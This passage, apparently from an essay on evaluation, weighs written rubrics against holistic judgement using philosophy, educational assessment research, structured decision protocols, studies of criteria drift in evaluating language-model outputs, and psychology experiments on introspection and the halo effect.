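Another argument, from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), applies to criteria of every kind, not just those for beauty. Someone has to decide which cases a rule covers. If that always took a second rule, applying the second would take a third, and so on without end. People do apply rules, so at some point they must do so without consulting another one. Kant called this ability judgement and thought that people could improve it by practice but couldn't learn it from instructions. A doctor, he said, may know many excellent rules and still blunder when applying them to a patient.

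The clinic will run into this problem when two evaluators disagree about its second criterion, that the letter tells the patient what to do next. One accepts "get in touch if you are worried" and the other doesn't. The clinic explains that the instruction must name an action and a time, and the evaluators then disagree about whether "soon" is a time. The clinic can keep adding explanations, and each will settle some disputes, but somebody will still have to decide how the words in each explanation apply.

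Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), showed that the difficulty remains even when the wording is precise. He describes a pupil who has learned to add two each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When told that he has made a mistake, he sincerely replies that he went on in the same way. The teacher can give him another explanation, but he could misunderstand that one too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule other than by interpreting it. People show that they have grasped a rule by how they apply it in actual cases, after training and as part of a shared practice.

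The regress shows that a rubric cannot remove judgement from evaluation. Someone who uses a rubric makes several small judgements instead of a single one about the whole letter. The regress gives no reason to prefer the single judgement, because applying a criterion such as "good letter" also takes judgement. It arises for "add two" and "the letter is under 200 words" just as it does for "the letter is kind", yet clerks who count words hardly ever disagree. Logic cannot settle whether a rubric is an improvement, since that depends on whether people make the small judgements more accurately and whether the results add up to the quality of the whole.

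### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The previous argument was that any explanation in words ends somewhere. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that in skilled work it ends early. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. A witness can assemble a good likeness from a police collection of noses, mouths and other features, but she can't say how she knows which nose matches the one she remembers.

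The witness's task resembles filling in a rubric. A list of parts lets her communicate something she couldn't have described unaided, but she still relies on an ability that the list doesn't contain. Polanyi also argued that people often know the parts only through the whole they make up. A pianist who starts thinking about her finger movements may lose track of the piece. If evaluators perceive quality in this way, breaking a letter into criteria could interfere with their perception of its quality, as well as describe that quality incompletely.

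His best-known example, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), comes with a formula. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side stays upright by steering into a curve. The curvature she needs increases with her angle of imbalance and decreases with the square of her speed:

$$\text{curvature} \propto \frac{\text{angle of imbalance}}{\text{speed}^2} .$$

A cyclist going twice as fast needs to turn only a quarter as sharply to correct the same imbalance. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the formula doesn't teach anyone to ride.

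The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among scientists. In the 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. His later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), separates several reasons why knowledge stays unspoken. A laser builder may fail to mention the length of a wire because he doesn't know it matters. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and people could in principle put all of it into words. The cyclist's knowledge is somatic, meaning that it stays tacit because of the limits of her body and brain. If bicycles toppled slowly enough, she could calculate each correction from Polanyi's formula. Cycling in traffic takes collective tacit knowledge, a feel for conventions that differ between cities and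 change over time. People pick it up by living among others who share those conventions.

How much a rubric can capture therefore depends on the kind of knowledge involved. An experienced doctor at the clinic may have left something out of the criteria only because nobody asked her about it, and a good interviewer could get it from her. Her sense of which phrases now sound patronising to patients is closer to collective knowledge. She could write down some examples, but the list would go out of date.

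We can predict what people will do even when they can't state what they know. An engineer can use Polanyi's formula to build a machine that balances a bicycle, even though cyclists have never heard of it. Goldberg's formulas likewise predicted psychologists' ratings fairly well without reproducing their thoughts. This is compatible with Sibley's view that a vase's delicacy depends on its ordinary features, so two vases alike in all of them will be equally delicate. The relation between those features and delicacy could be regular and learnable from examples even if it is too complicated for anyone to write down.

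This reply is more useful for predicting judgements than for writing rubrics. A model trained on thousands of evaluators' choices may predict the next choice well without containing any criterion that a person can read. Researchers have recently begun to measure this articulability gap, the part of people's predictable shared preference that such a model captures and written criteria miss. Polanyi's argument gives a reason to expect a gap but no estimate of its size.

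### Marking essays without preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that marking complex university work against a fixed list of criteria can distort the grades, and that the method itself is at fault. He limits the argument to tasks with no single best answer, such as essays, designs and performances. For some technical projects, he says, quality may consist entirely of effectiveness, efficiency and robustness, and he does not object to scoring these separately.

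Sadler describes two common schemes. One is a weighted sum like the clinic's, except that the marker rates the work on a scale for each criterion. The other is a grid with a row for each criterion and a description of each level of performance. The marker picks the description that fits best in each row and usually adds up the corresponding points. Students normally see the criteria before they begin. Universities increasingly adopted such schemes from the mid-1990s, hoping to make marking less arbitrary and to show students the reasons for their grades.

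Sadler starts by distinguishing *a* quality, meaning one property of a work, from quality, which belongs to the work as a whole. To explain how good a complex essay is, a marker has to refer to several criteria. But essays can be equally good in very different ways, because students interpret the task differently and make different choices, as universities want them to. A fixed list of criteria with fixed weights often misses what is distinctive about a particular essay. Sadler concludes that even markers who never made a mistake would grade many works differently by criteria than by overall judgement.

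Adding another criterion may not solve this. Suppose a scheme gives 40% to argument, 30% to evidence, 20% to organisation and 10% to style. Two essays each get 7 out of 10 on everything, so both score 70. One is careful and conventional, and the marker thinks 70 is right. The other contains an original idea, and she thinks it deserves 85. She adds originality to the scheme with a weight of 20% and shrinks the other weights in proportion. The original essay gets 10 out of 10 for originality and rises to 76, still short of 85. The conventional one gets 3 and falls to 62, although she hasn't changed her mind about it. A larger weight for originality would raise the original essay's score but lower the conventional one's further.

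In the method that Sadler thinks deserves another look, the marker reads the whole work, notices whatever stands out and forms an overall view of its quality. She then places the work directly on the grading scale. Afterwards she explains the grade, and any such explanation has to refer to criteria. These can differ from one essay to the next. She would mention originality in her comments on the first essay but might not on the second.

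The argument's weakness is that it has no independent standard for comparing the two grades. Sadler writes that no independent method can validate teachers' judgements of quality, and he admits that asking which procedure comes closer to the "true" grade begs the question of what a true grade is. A difference between the two grades therefore doesn't show which one is wrong. The marker in the example is sure that her 85 is correct, but someone who trusts the scheme could say that a clever idea led her to overlook how ordinary the evidence and organisation were.

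The assumption that markers make no mistakes also matters, because Goldberg's case for formulas was that people make many. The two arguments concern different errors, which can be weighed against each other. Suppose that true grades exist, and that the scheme gets four essays in five exactly right and the fifth wrong by 15 marks. Its average squared error is 15²/5, or 45. A marker who judges essays as wholes makes only random errors, with a standard deviation of 8 marks, so her average squared error is 64 and the scheme does better. If a second marker with independent errors of the same size also grades every essay, the average of their two grades has an average squared error of 32, and direct judgement does better. Even if Sadler is entirely right about what fixed criteria miss, a university with only one marker per essay might still be wise to use them.

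Naming the criteria after the verdict also risks hiding the real reason for a grade. A marker who dislikes an essay's political conclusion can nearly always find a real fault to mention, and the student will read a sincere explanation that had nothing to do with the grade. Preset criteria don't prevent this, because the marker can lower the scores on them to match her overall impression. Researchers have observed lecturers marking to study how far the reasons they give match what they do.

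### Whose perception counts

All these arguments rely on the perception of a competent evaluator, so they need an account of who is competent. Hume gave one in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepted that people's tastes differ and that beauty depends on feeling, but he denied that every taste is equally good. As Avcı summarises the essay, a good critic has sound understanding, a delicate imagination and practice in a particular art, has made many comparisons within that art, and is free of prejudice. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics.

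Some of these conditions are easy to check. A clinic can find out how many patient letters an evaluator has read and whether she knows who wrote the draft she is judging. Delicacy is harder to check, and the reasoning risks being circular if the only evidence that a critic perceives quality well is that she agrees with other people known for perceiving it well. Practice alone isn't enough, at least for prediction, as Einhorn found with the doctors who rated Hodgkin's disease.

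Hume tried to meet the difficulty with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The men had perceived something real before anyone could prove it. Hume compares discovering general rules of composition to finding the key. Rules don't give anyone the ability to taste, but they can expose a bad critic who insists that his own response is as good as any other. Someone can show him a principle in works he admires, then point out the same principle in the passage where he noticed nothing.

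## The case for using criteria and direct judgement together

Many people who advise on evaluation give criteria a supporting role, as Hume did with rules. The evaluator goes through written criteria so that she looks at everything relevant, then makes the final judgement herself. These advisers accept that unaided impressions are unreliable and that any list leaves something out.

### Interviewing recruits

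The best-known example is the Israeli army's interview for new recruits, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman redesigned in the mid-1950s as a 21-year-old lieutenant. Until then, according to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), interviewers had chatted with each recruit for fifteen minutes and decided where to send him. These decisions looked very poor when the army compared them with the recruits' performance a few months later.

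Kahneman picked six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what people then called "masculine pride". He wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held. Interviewers had to score each trait before going on to the next, without worrying about their general impression. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls that they complained he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to close their eyes after scoring the last trait, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give him one overall rating. He later told the bank UBS that intuition is okay as long as it doesn't come too early.

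The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old interviews had. Kahneman writes in his book that the closing impression did about as well as the six scores. Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony report in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) that the two together predicted best. They give no correlations, but conclude that overall judgement is much more accurate when it comes at the end of a structured process.

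That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because Kahneman changed the questions as well as the order. Interviewers who asked his factual questions and then gave only an overall rating might have improved just as much. Nor does the success of the combination prove that the closing impression caught something the six traits missed. If two ratings each correlate $r$ with performance and $\rho$ with each other, their average, once they are on the same scale, has the correlation

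$$r_{\text{average}} = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}} .$$

With $r = 0.30$ and $\rho = 0.50$, this comes to 0.35. The improvement could reflect real insight, but it would also appear if both ratings measured the same thing with different random errors, as when Goldberg averaged the judgements of his 29 psychologists.

### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned the interview into the Mediating Assessments Protocol, a general method for making important decisions. Their main example is a company board deciding whether to buy a competitor.

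The team investigating the purchase first lists the few things that matter most, such as cost savings, hidden liabilities and the quality of the other firm's managers. It writes a chapter on each and ends the chapter by rating how strongly that evidence alone supports or weighs against the purchase, leaving aside how important the topic is. The board then takes the chapters in order, and members decide individually and then as a group whether to accept or change each rating. Nobody may comment on the purchase as a whole until the board has finished the last chapter, unless someone discovers a fact that would rule the purchase out at once, such as accounting fraud. The chair then displays all the ratings together, and the board discusses the purchase as a whole and votes.

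The reason for the delay is that people form an impression early, often from very little, and then change it slowly. They ask questions that tend to confirm it and interpret ambiguous facts in its favour, so the impression becomes more consistent than the facts justify. An investor impressed by a product demonstration, for example, may then rate the company's managers too highly. Psychologists call this influence of a general impression on separate scores the halo effect.

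The protocol doesn't assign fixed weights. Kahneman and his co-authors say that executives reject fixed weights because they leave no room for intuition, including about how the criteria interact. Some criteria still come first. For example, a company choosing a new technology should settle whether it works before discussing its cost. Putting such criteria first addresses a weakness of the clinic's weighted sum, in which clear instructions could compensate for a wrong test result.

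Ratings in the protocol can also be comparative. One venture capital firm keeps a list of company founders it has met, and asks whether a new founder's technical skills put her with the best six or with those in the second quartile. The firm rates each quality separately, as it would with a rubric, but does so by comparing the founder with others.

The firm's partners said the method saved time and had improved several investments, but this is weak evidence because they had chosen to adopt it. The MIT Sloan Management Review article acknowledges that measuring the effects will take years. The main support for the method comes from dozens of studies that have found structured job interviews more accurate than unstructured ones.

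The clinic would have trouble copying the procedure exactly. A board can examine a firm's debts and its managers from different documents, and can even give the two tasks to different people. But an evaluator checking whether a letter states the test result correctly has to read the letter, and will have noticed its tone by the time she finds the result. She will probably form an overall verdict even if she postpones announcing it.

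### Scoring first or judging first

Sadler's marker works in the opposite order, grading the whole essay before she names any criteria. This keeps the criteria from shaping her overall impression. Scoring the criteria first keeps an early liking for the work from inflating every score, and makes it harder to overlook a dull but important fault.

Suppose an evaluator has given the clinic's letter A ten points and letter B eight. If the clinic then asks which letter is better, she may say A simply because she has seen the totals. The clinic will then never find out that most people who read the letters without the rubric prefer B. If she had written down her preference before scoring, the clinic could have seen the conflict and looked for a missing criterion. The raters of Indian synthetic speech stated a preference first for much the same reason. However, an evaluator who has already chosen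 B may score it generously on the rubric. A clinic that can pay for two evaluators could have one judge whole letters and the other score the criteria, then compare the results.

### Criteria and verdicts that correct each other

Comparing the results is useful only if the clinic is prepared to change something when they conflict. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described how this could work for rules of reasoning. He argued that we justify a rule by showing that it leads to inferences we accept, and an inference by showing that it follows rules we accept. When the two conflict, we give up whichever we are less committed to. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

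John Rawls used the same approach for principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which principles and particular judgements agree. He thought people should start only from their considered judgements, which they make confidently, when they are calm and have nothing to gain. They may revise even these if they conflict with principles that otherwise seem right.

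Criteria and direct judgement can each expose mistakes in the other. At the clinic, the rubric ranks letter A first, but the evaluators prefer B. Suppose they reread B and find that its extra words explain what the test result means. They don't consider this a fault, so the clinic replaces its word limit with "contains nothing the patient doesn't need". The new criterion counts against another letter, which one evaluator had liked for its long, friendly opening about the weather. She rereads it, decides that the opening would irritate a worried patient, and lowers her mark.

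Agreement between criteria and verdicts doesn't show that either is right. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that many gamblers expect red after a run of black, and would readily accept a rule saying that red is then more likely. Their rule and judgements agree, but both are wrong. Evaluators who mistake length for thoroughness could likewise settle on a criterion that rewards length. Rawls's fuller version of the method also asks people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them. A gambler who did this would encounter probability theory. The clinic could check its criteria and verdicts by finding out how much patients understood after reading each letter.

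### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners revise their criteria in sessions of about an hour. Most worked on a system that used a language model to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The participants used a tool that suggests criteria and writes several automatic checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

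The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they also had to mark outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift, which includes both adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output and reinterpreting an existing one. The same five participants did both. Two participants began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then saw how often this happened and decided that *most* of the items should be proper nouns. One of these two also admitted marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Both participants who marked some outputs before choosing criteria found it useful, and another wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples first.

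A separate test gives some support to involving people in the choice of criteria. On product descriptions, four checks based on criteria that the researchers chose caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Each set wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, the two methods performed equally well. The researchers had decided which outputs were bad themselves, which may have helped them choose the right criteria.

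Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time to think about an unfamiliar task would have stopped participants' criteria from drifting, because participants were adapting them to what the model produced, and a new model would produce something else. The two participants in the proper-noun example may therefore have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it, though they may instead have realised that one stray common noun does no harm.

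In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility. They compare it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for answers to three requests in their field, such as one for advice on losing weight. They then read three answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria. Ten people who had used such services and five language models did the same.

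Some of the changes to the criteria look like learning. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion ruling out both. Other changes are harder to interpret. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading any answers, but an average of 4.2 each afterwards. They may have noticed a real omission, or the answers may have drawn their attention to presentation. After reading an answer that opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, one dietitian required answers to say right away whether a food was a good choice. The language models showed the clearest signs of overfitting. Their later criteria mostly described what the answers already contained, and they didn't add criteria for things that were missing.

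Testing the criteria on new outputs would help separate the two explanations. If people have learned something, their revised criteria should match other evaluators' verdicts on those outputs better than the original criteria do. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether any set of criteria gave more reliable scores. They recommend that experts write criteria from the request alone, before any output can influence them, and return later to look for errors and omissions if the budget allows. Ordinary users would contribute criteria about clarity while trying out the system. Nobody has tested this workflow in practice, but it would at least leave a record of what the experts wanted before they saw the model's outputs.

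### Bias in the final verdict

Scoring criteria carefully may achieve little if the evaluator can ignore the scores at the end. A hiring committee may rate every candidate fairly on each requirement and still choose the tall man with the deep voice because he seems strongest overall. Random error can also return at this stage. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a later account by Kahneman, Sibony and a co-author, gives reducing such error as a primary aim, but board members who see the same ratings can easily reach different verdicts if they have no fixed weights for combining them.

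People who trust formulas would therefore stop at the scores. Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should disregard the prediction. But people see such exceptions too often. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians generally do worse when they can overrule a formula than when they follow it.

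Kahneman and his co-authors concede that their protocol can't eliminate bias, but argue that it makes bias less likely to decide the outcome, because the board sees all the ratings before anyone can argue for the purchase as a whole. This is plausible, but the army's results support a more cautious procedure. Kahneman recalls giving the closing impression the same weight as the six trait scores together. If prejudice raised an interviewer's impression of a recruit by two points on a five-point scale but didn't affect the trait scores, the recruit's final rating would rise by only one point. The protocol doesn't limit the effect of bias in this way, because the board's overall judgement is the decision.

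Evaluators who want the final say can still record rubric scores alongside their own verdicts and look for a pattern in the disagreements. If the clinic's evaluators depart from the rubric mostly to favour longer letters, the clinic could pad some letters with sentences that give the patient no new information and check whether the evaluators prefer the padded versions.

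## Do evaluators use the criteria they state?

The clinic could pad some letters to find out whether length sways its evaluators, but asking them would be easier. People who write rubrics often ask experienced evaluators what they look for. If those evaluators don't know what their verdicts depend on, a rubric built from their answers measures something else, even if each criterion sounds sensible.

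The three positions differ on how much it matters if evaluators don't use the criteria they state. People who believe that evaluators perceive quality expect stated criteria to miss much of what drives a verdict. People who want to replace direct judgement have less reason to worry about the gap. If evaluators say they value accuracy but respond to length, a rubric that scores accuracy will disagree with them, and may be better for that reason. The gap is most troublesome for people who use criteria and verdicts to correct each other, because they need to know whether an evaluator who cites a criterion was really applying it.

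### The reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people have to explain why they liked something, they work out what would plausibly make a person like it and report that. Their explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

In a well-known demonstration, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in what looked like a consumer survey. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

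Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reply that people probably weren't choosing by position. A shopper might look along the row from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last. If the stockings are identical, she will end up with the rightmost pair, but she is telling the truth when she says she chose on quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats over several days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. The day predicts her choice but isn't her reason for it. A published commentary on Newell and Shanks adds that because the stockings were identical, people had no good reason to report, so any reason they gave had to be wrong. Essays and clinic letters do differ in quality, so evaluators may describe their reasons for judging them more accurately.

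Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is harder to dismiss and much closer to marking. Students watched an interview in which a college teacher with a European accent was either pleasant and enthusiastic or rigid and distrustful of his students. Most who saw the pleasant version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as attractive, while most who saw the cold version found all three irritating. This is the halo effect again. The ratings of his mannerisms could be partly fair, because a man who behaves coldly may also move differently, but that hardly explains the ratings of his accent. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less.

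People can also name a cause that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the students' ratings of emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have much the same effect. Both groups seem to have relied on a common belief about what makes writing moving. A rubric based on interviews with these readers would have included vivid physical detail as a criterion.

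Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. They also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, and allow that people might do better if they were interrupted in the middle of a judgement or coached in observing their own thoughts. Newell and Shanks cite later studies which found that people predict their own responses better than outside observers can, which Nisbett and Wilson had doubted.

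Self-reports therefore seem more useful than the stocking study suggests, though more so for some criteria than others. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause of the response. An evaluator who rejects a letter because it gives the wrong test result will probably say so. If she prefers a letter because it is long, or because she liked the first sentence, she may sincerely give a different reason. The clinic can test a stated reason as Nisbett and Wilson did with the Updike extract, by removing the feature that evaluators mention and seeing whether their ratings change.

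### Verdicts that change when people explain them

Asking people for reasons may change their judgements as well as produce wrong explanations. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already rated. About half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about something unrelated. The correlation with the tasters' ratings was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

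For five jams without ties, a rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{D}{20},$$

where $D$ is found by taking the difference between a student's rank and the experts' rank for each jam, squaring it, and adding up the five results. A student who ranked the jams at random would average a $D$ of 20. The two correlations correspond to a $D$ of 9 without reasons and about 18 with them, so the students who explained themselves agreed with the experts hardly more than chance would produce.

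Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and base their ratings on those. Newell and Shanks, in a later book extracted in the MIT Press Reader, raise another possibility. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have been writing about tastes they no longer remembered well. Five students in an early version of the experiment explained each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed better with the experts. Five students are too few to settle the question, but the doubt is reasonable. The students may also have tried to make their ratings match the reasons they had just written, in case the experimenters were checking for consistency.

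The second study comes closer to using a rubric. It compared 243 students' choices among psychology courses with the opinions of students who had already taken them. Students who only read the information about the courses made choices that agreed more with those opinions than students who also wrote down reasons or judged every piece of information about every course. AcaWiki's summary of the research, *Thinking Too Much*, reports that judging everything had the stronger effect. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who consider many attributes see the options as more alike, because nearly every course has something good and something bad about it.

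Wilson and Schooler's result does not necessarily contradict Dawes's finding that simply adding up scores beat expert judges. Dawes's formulas did the adding and used only a few items that someone had selected as relevant, while Wilson and Schooler's students had to combine all their separate judgements into a choice themselves. Their result is a reason for caution when an evaluator goes through a long checklist and then gives an overall verdict, but it provides little evidence about rubrics that add up the scores.

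Agreement with experts is also a questionable standard for jam, since nobody is mistaken in preferring a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore used people's later satisfaction as the standard. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope. Half the women described what they liked and disliked about each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies and careers. Each woman could then take a poster home without the experimenter seeing which one she chose. Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had.

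The women gave more reasons for liking the humorous posters than for disliking them, and about as many of each for the paintings. Their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written, with an average correlation of 0.93. When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than those who had not. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons had faded by then and the women had gone back to their usual way of looking at pictures.

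That explanation fits the women who took a humorous poster, though the experimenter reached only six of them in the group that gave reasons. It fits less well with the women who took a painting. Those who gave reasons were less satisfied than those who didn't, even though they had made the choice that supposedly suited them. The drop in satisfaction appeared mainly among women who had taken few art courses, but the difference between women with more and less training was not statistically significant, so it only suggests that expertise matters.

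Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested the effect of expertise directly, measuring memory rather than preference. People tasted a red wine and then tried to pick it out from other wines, some after first describing it from memory. Regular drinkers without training recognised the wine less often if they had described it. Describing it did not impair recognition among non-drinkers or trained experts. Melcher and Schooler suggest that description interferes when people can taste more than they have words for. On this account, experts were unaffected because they had the vocabulary, and non-drinkers because they had little tasting ability to disrupt.

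A later attempt to replicate the effect had the opposite result. According to The Psychologist, Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tested 20 novices and 20 established drinkers without expert training, and both groups recognised the wine better after describing it. It is therefore unclear whether describing a wine makes untrained drinkers worse at recognising it. Neither study asked participants how good a wine was.

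Some psychologists have gone further and claimed that people make better complex decisions without thinking about them, but many researchers have failed to reproduce the effect. In one experiment that The MIT Press Reader describes, 60% of people picked the best of four fictional cars after being distracted by anagrams, but only 25% did so after thinking hard, which is no better than guessing. An experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction in any condition tested. The evidence for caution about written reasons is stronger, but it comes mostly from small groups of students judging things they had little practice in judging, whereas professional evaluators have had years to develop both the perception and the vocabulary.

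### Lecturers thinking aloud

Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to say what they were thinking while they marked two of their own students' assignments. Because the lecturers spoke as they marked, they didn't have to reconstruct their reasoning afterwards, which was one problem with Nisbett and Wilson's questions. Their universities expected them to mark against published criteria.

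None of the 12 lecturers marked separate elements and then combined the marks. Most noticed things as they read, placed the essay in a broad band such as first class or upper second, and then checked and refined that judgement until they reached a percentage. Others went from the band to the final mark almost at once. Seven mentioned criteria aloud, but usually after they had a grade in mind. Only six used a written document to help them decide on a mark, and five of those six worked in teacher training, which is inspected more closely and has a stronger habit of marking to criteria. Four had no document with them. Only one lecturer read the criteria before starting.

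Bloxham and colleagues argue that lecturers don't consult criteria merely to defend a decision they have already made. As evidence, they cite a lecturer who had been thinking of an essay as an upper second, began to wonder whether it was a first, and checked the faculty's grid to find out. In other cases, lecturers do seem to use the criteria to defend a decision. One went through structure, clarity and referencing, called the essay a high C, gave it 58, and noted that this made all the learning outcomes satisfactory.

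When lecturers used criteria during reading, they mostly checked whether something was present rather than how well the student had done it. They also gave credit that the criteria didn't provide for. One said that a paragraph on levels of history was "not in the criteria" but would earn the student something anyway. Another thought the grid's requirements for an upper second were too low. Both lecturers resemble Sadler's marker, who wanted to give 85 to an essay that scored 70 under her scheme.

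The lecturers were supposed to rate each essay on its own, but two-thirds of them compared it with others. One decided at the end that his mark for the first essay was too low compared with his mark for the second, and moved the marks further apart. Bloxham and colleagues acknowledge that giving people two essays encourages comparison, but the lecturers also referred to essays from outside the study. One lecturer couldn't work out what was wrong with several weak essays until she read a good one. So even when a marking scheme sets fixed standards, markers may use other students' work to decide what those standards mean.

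All 12 lecturers were volunteers, mostly from education and the humanities, and they knew they were being recorded. They may also have applied criteria they didn't mention, since someone who has marked essays for 15 years may know the grid by heart. And the comments they made while reading may not explain the bands they gave. For example, they complained constantly about apostrophes and italics but insisted that these hardly affected the mark. They may have been right, but people who disliked a teacher's accent were equally sure about what had influenced them, and they were mistaken.

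Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, examined what 24 experienced assessors in four subjects noticed when they distinguished between pieces of student work. The assessors differed in which criteria they used, how they ranked them and how they scored the same work on them, which suggests that they had not simply memorised the same criteria. A university can reduce some of this variation by printing one list with fixed weights, but markers who agree that argument is worth 40% could still disagree about whether a particular essay has a good one.

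Practice may also be changing. Bloxham, in *'You can see the quality in front of your eyes'*, reviews older studies in which lecturers rarely consulted criteria, and newer ones in which some used them for confidence or combined them with their own experience. She suggests that written standards may now be shaping the unwritten ones. If so, a lecturer who has used a grid for years could be judging work directly, but by standards she learned from the grid.

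### Justification or poor application

Evaluators may use written criteria mainly to justify verdicts they reach by other means. Or the criteria may be usable, but evaluators apply them badly because nobody has trained them or made them take the criteria seriously. If the criteria only justify verdicts already reached, giving evaluators a different list should change their comments but not their grades. If the problem is poor application, practice with the criteria should make evaluators agree more and base their scores on the right features of the work.

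Halo effects are a problem on either reading, because they can leave a completed rubric with little more information than a single overall mark. Suppose an evaluator scores a letter on $n$ equally weighted criteria, and her error on each has a variance of 1. If $\rho$ is the correlation between her errors on any two criteria, the variance of the error in the average score is

$$V = \frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

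With four criteria and unrelated errors, the variance falls to 0.25. If her general liking for the letter gives the errors a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 0.70. Extending the rubric to ten criteria lowers it only to 0.64, so the evaluator does much more work to record roughly the same impression.

When an evaluator's scores on different criteria rise and fall together, one impression may be influencing them all. Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character were too closely related to be believed. But good essays often really are good in several ways, so related scores aren't enough to show a halo effect. Ali Reza Rezaei and Michael Lovorn avoided this problem in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (2010) by writing the answers themselves. They wrote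 one that was fluent and free of errors but didn't fully answer the question, and another that covered everything the question asked for but had poor grammar and spelling. The markers' scores depended more on the mechanics of the writing than on its content, even when they used a rubric.

Essays leave room for honest disagreement about quality, so a public health code makes a useful comparison. In an experiment reported in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), the legal scholar Daniel Ho had pairs of restaurant inspectors in King County, Washington, visit the same premises together and record violations separately. They disagreed 60% of the time, even though they were applying the same code. Taste can't explain much of that disagreement, but inspectors also have to decide whether what they see counts as a violation and whether it is serious enough to write down, and the code evidently didn't settle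 those questions.

Ho had randomly assigned half of the county's inspectors to these joint visits, which lasted about four months, with weekly meetings to discuss disagreements. When the inspectors worked alone, those in the programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the others, and differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. This supports the second reading, at least for health codes, because practice changed how people applied unchanged criteria. But recording more violations isn't necessarily more accurate, since the inspectors could have agreed to be stricter.

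Training has had a more limited effect on essay markers. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (1998), Sara Weigle studied 16 markers of compositions by learners of English, before and after the markers were trained. Training made each marker's own marking more consistent, but some markers remained clearly harsher than others. The added consistency is still useful, because a university could correct for a marker's harshness by adding marks only if that harshness is steady.

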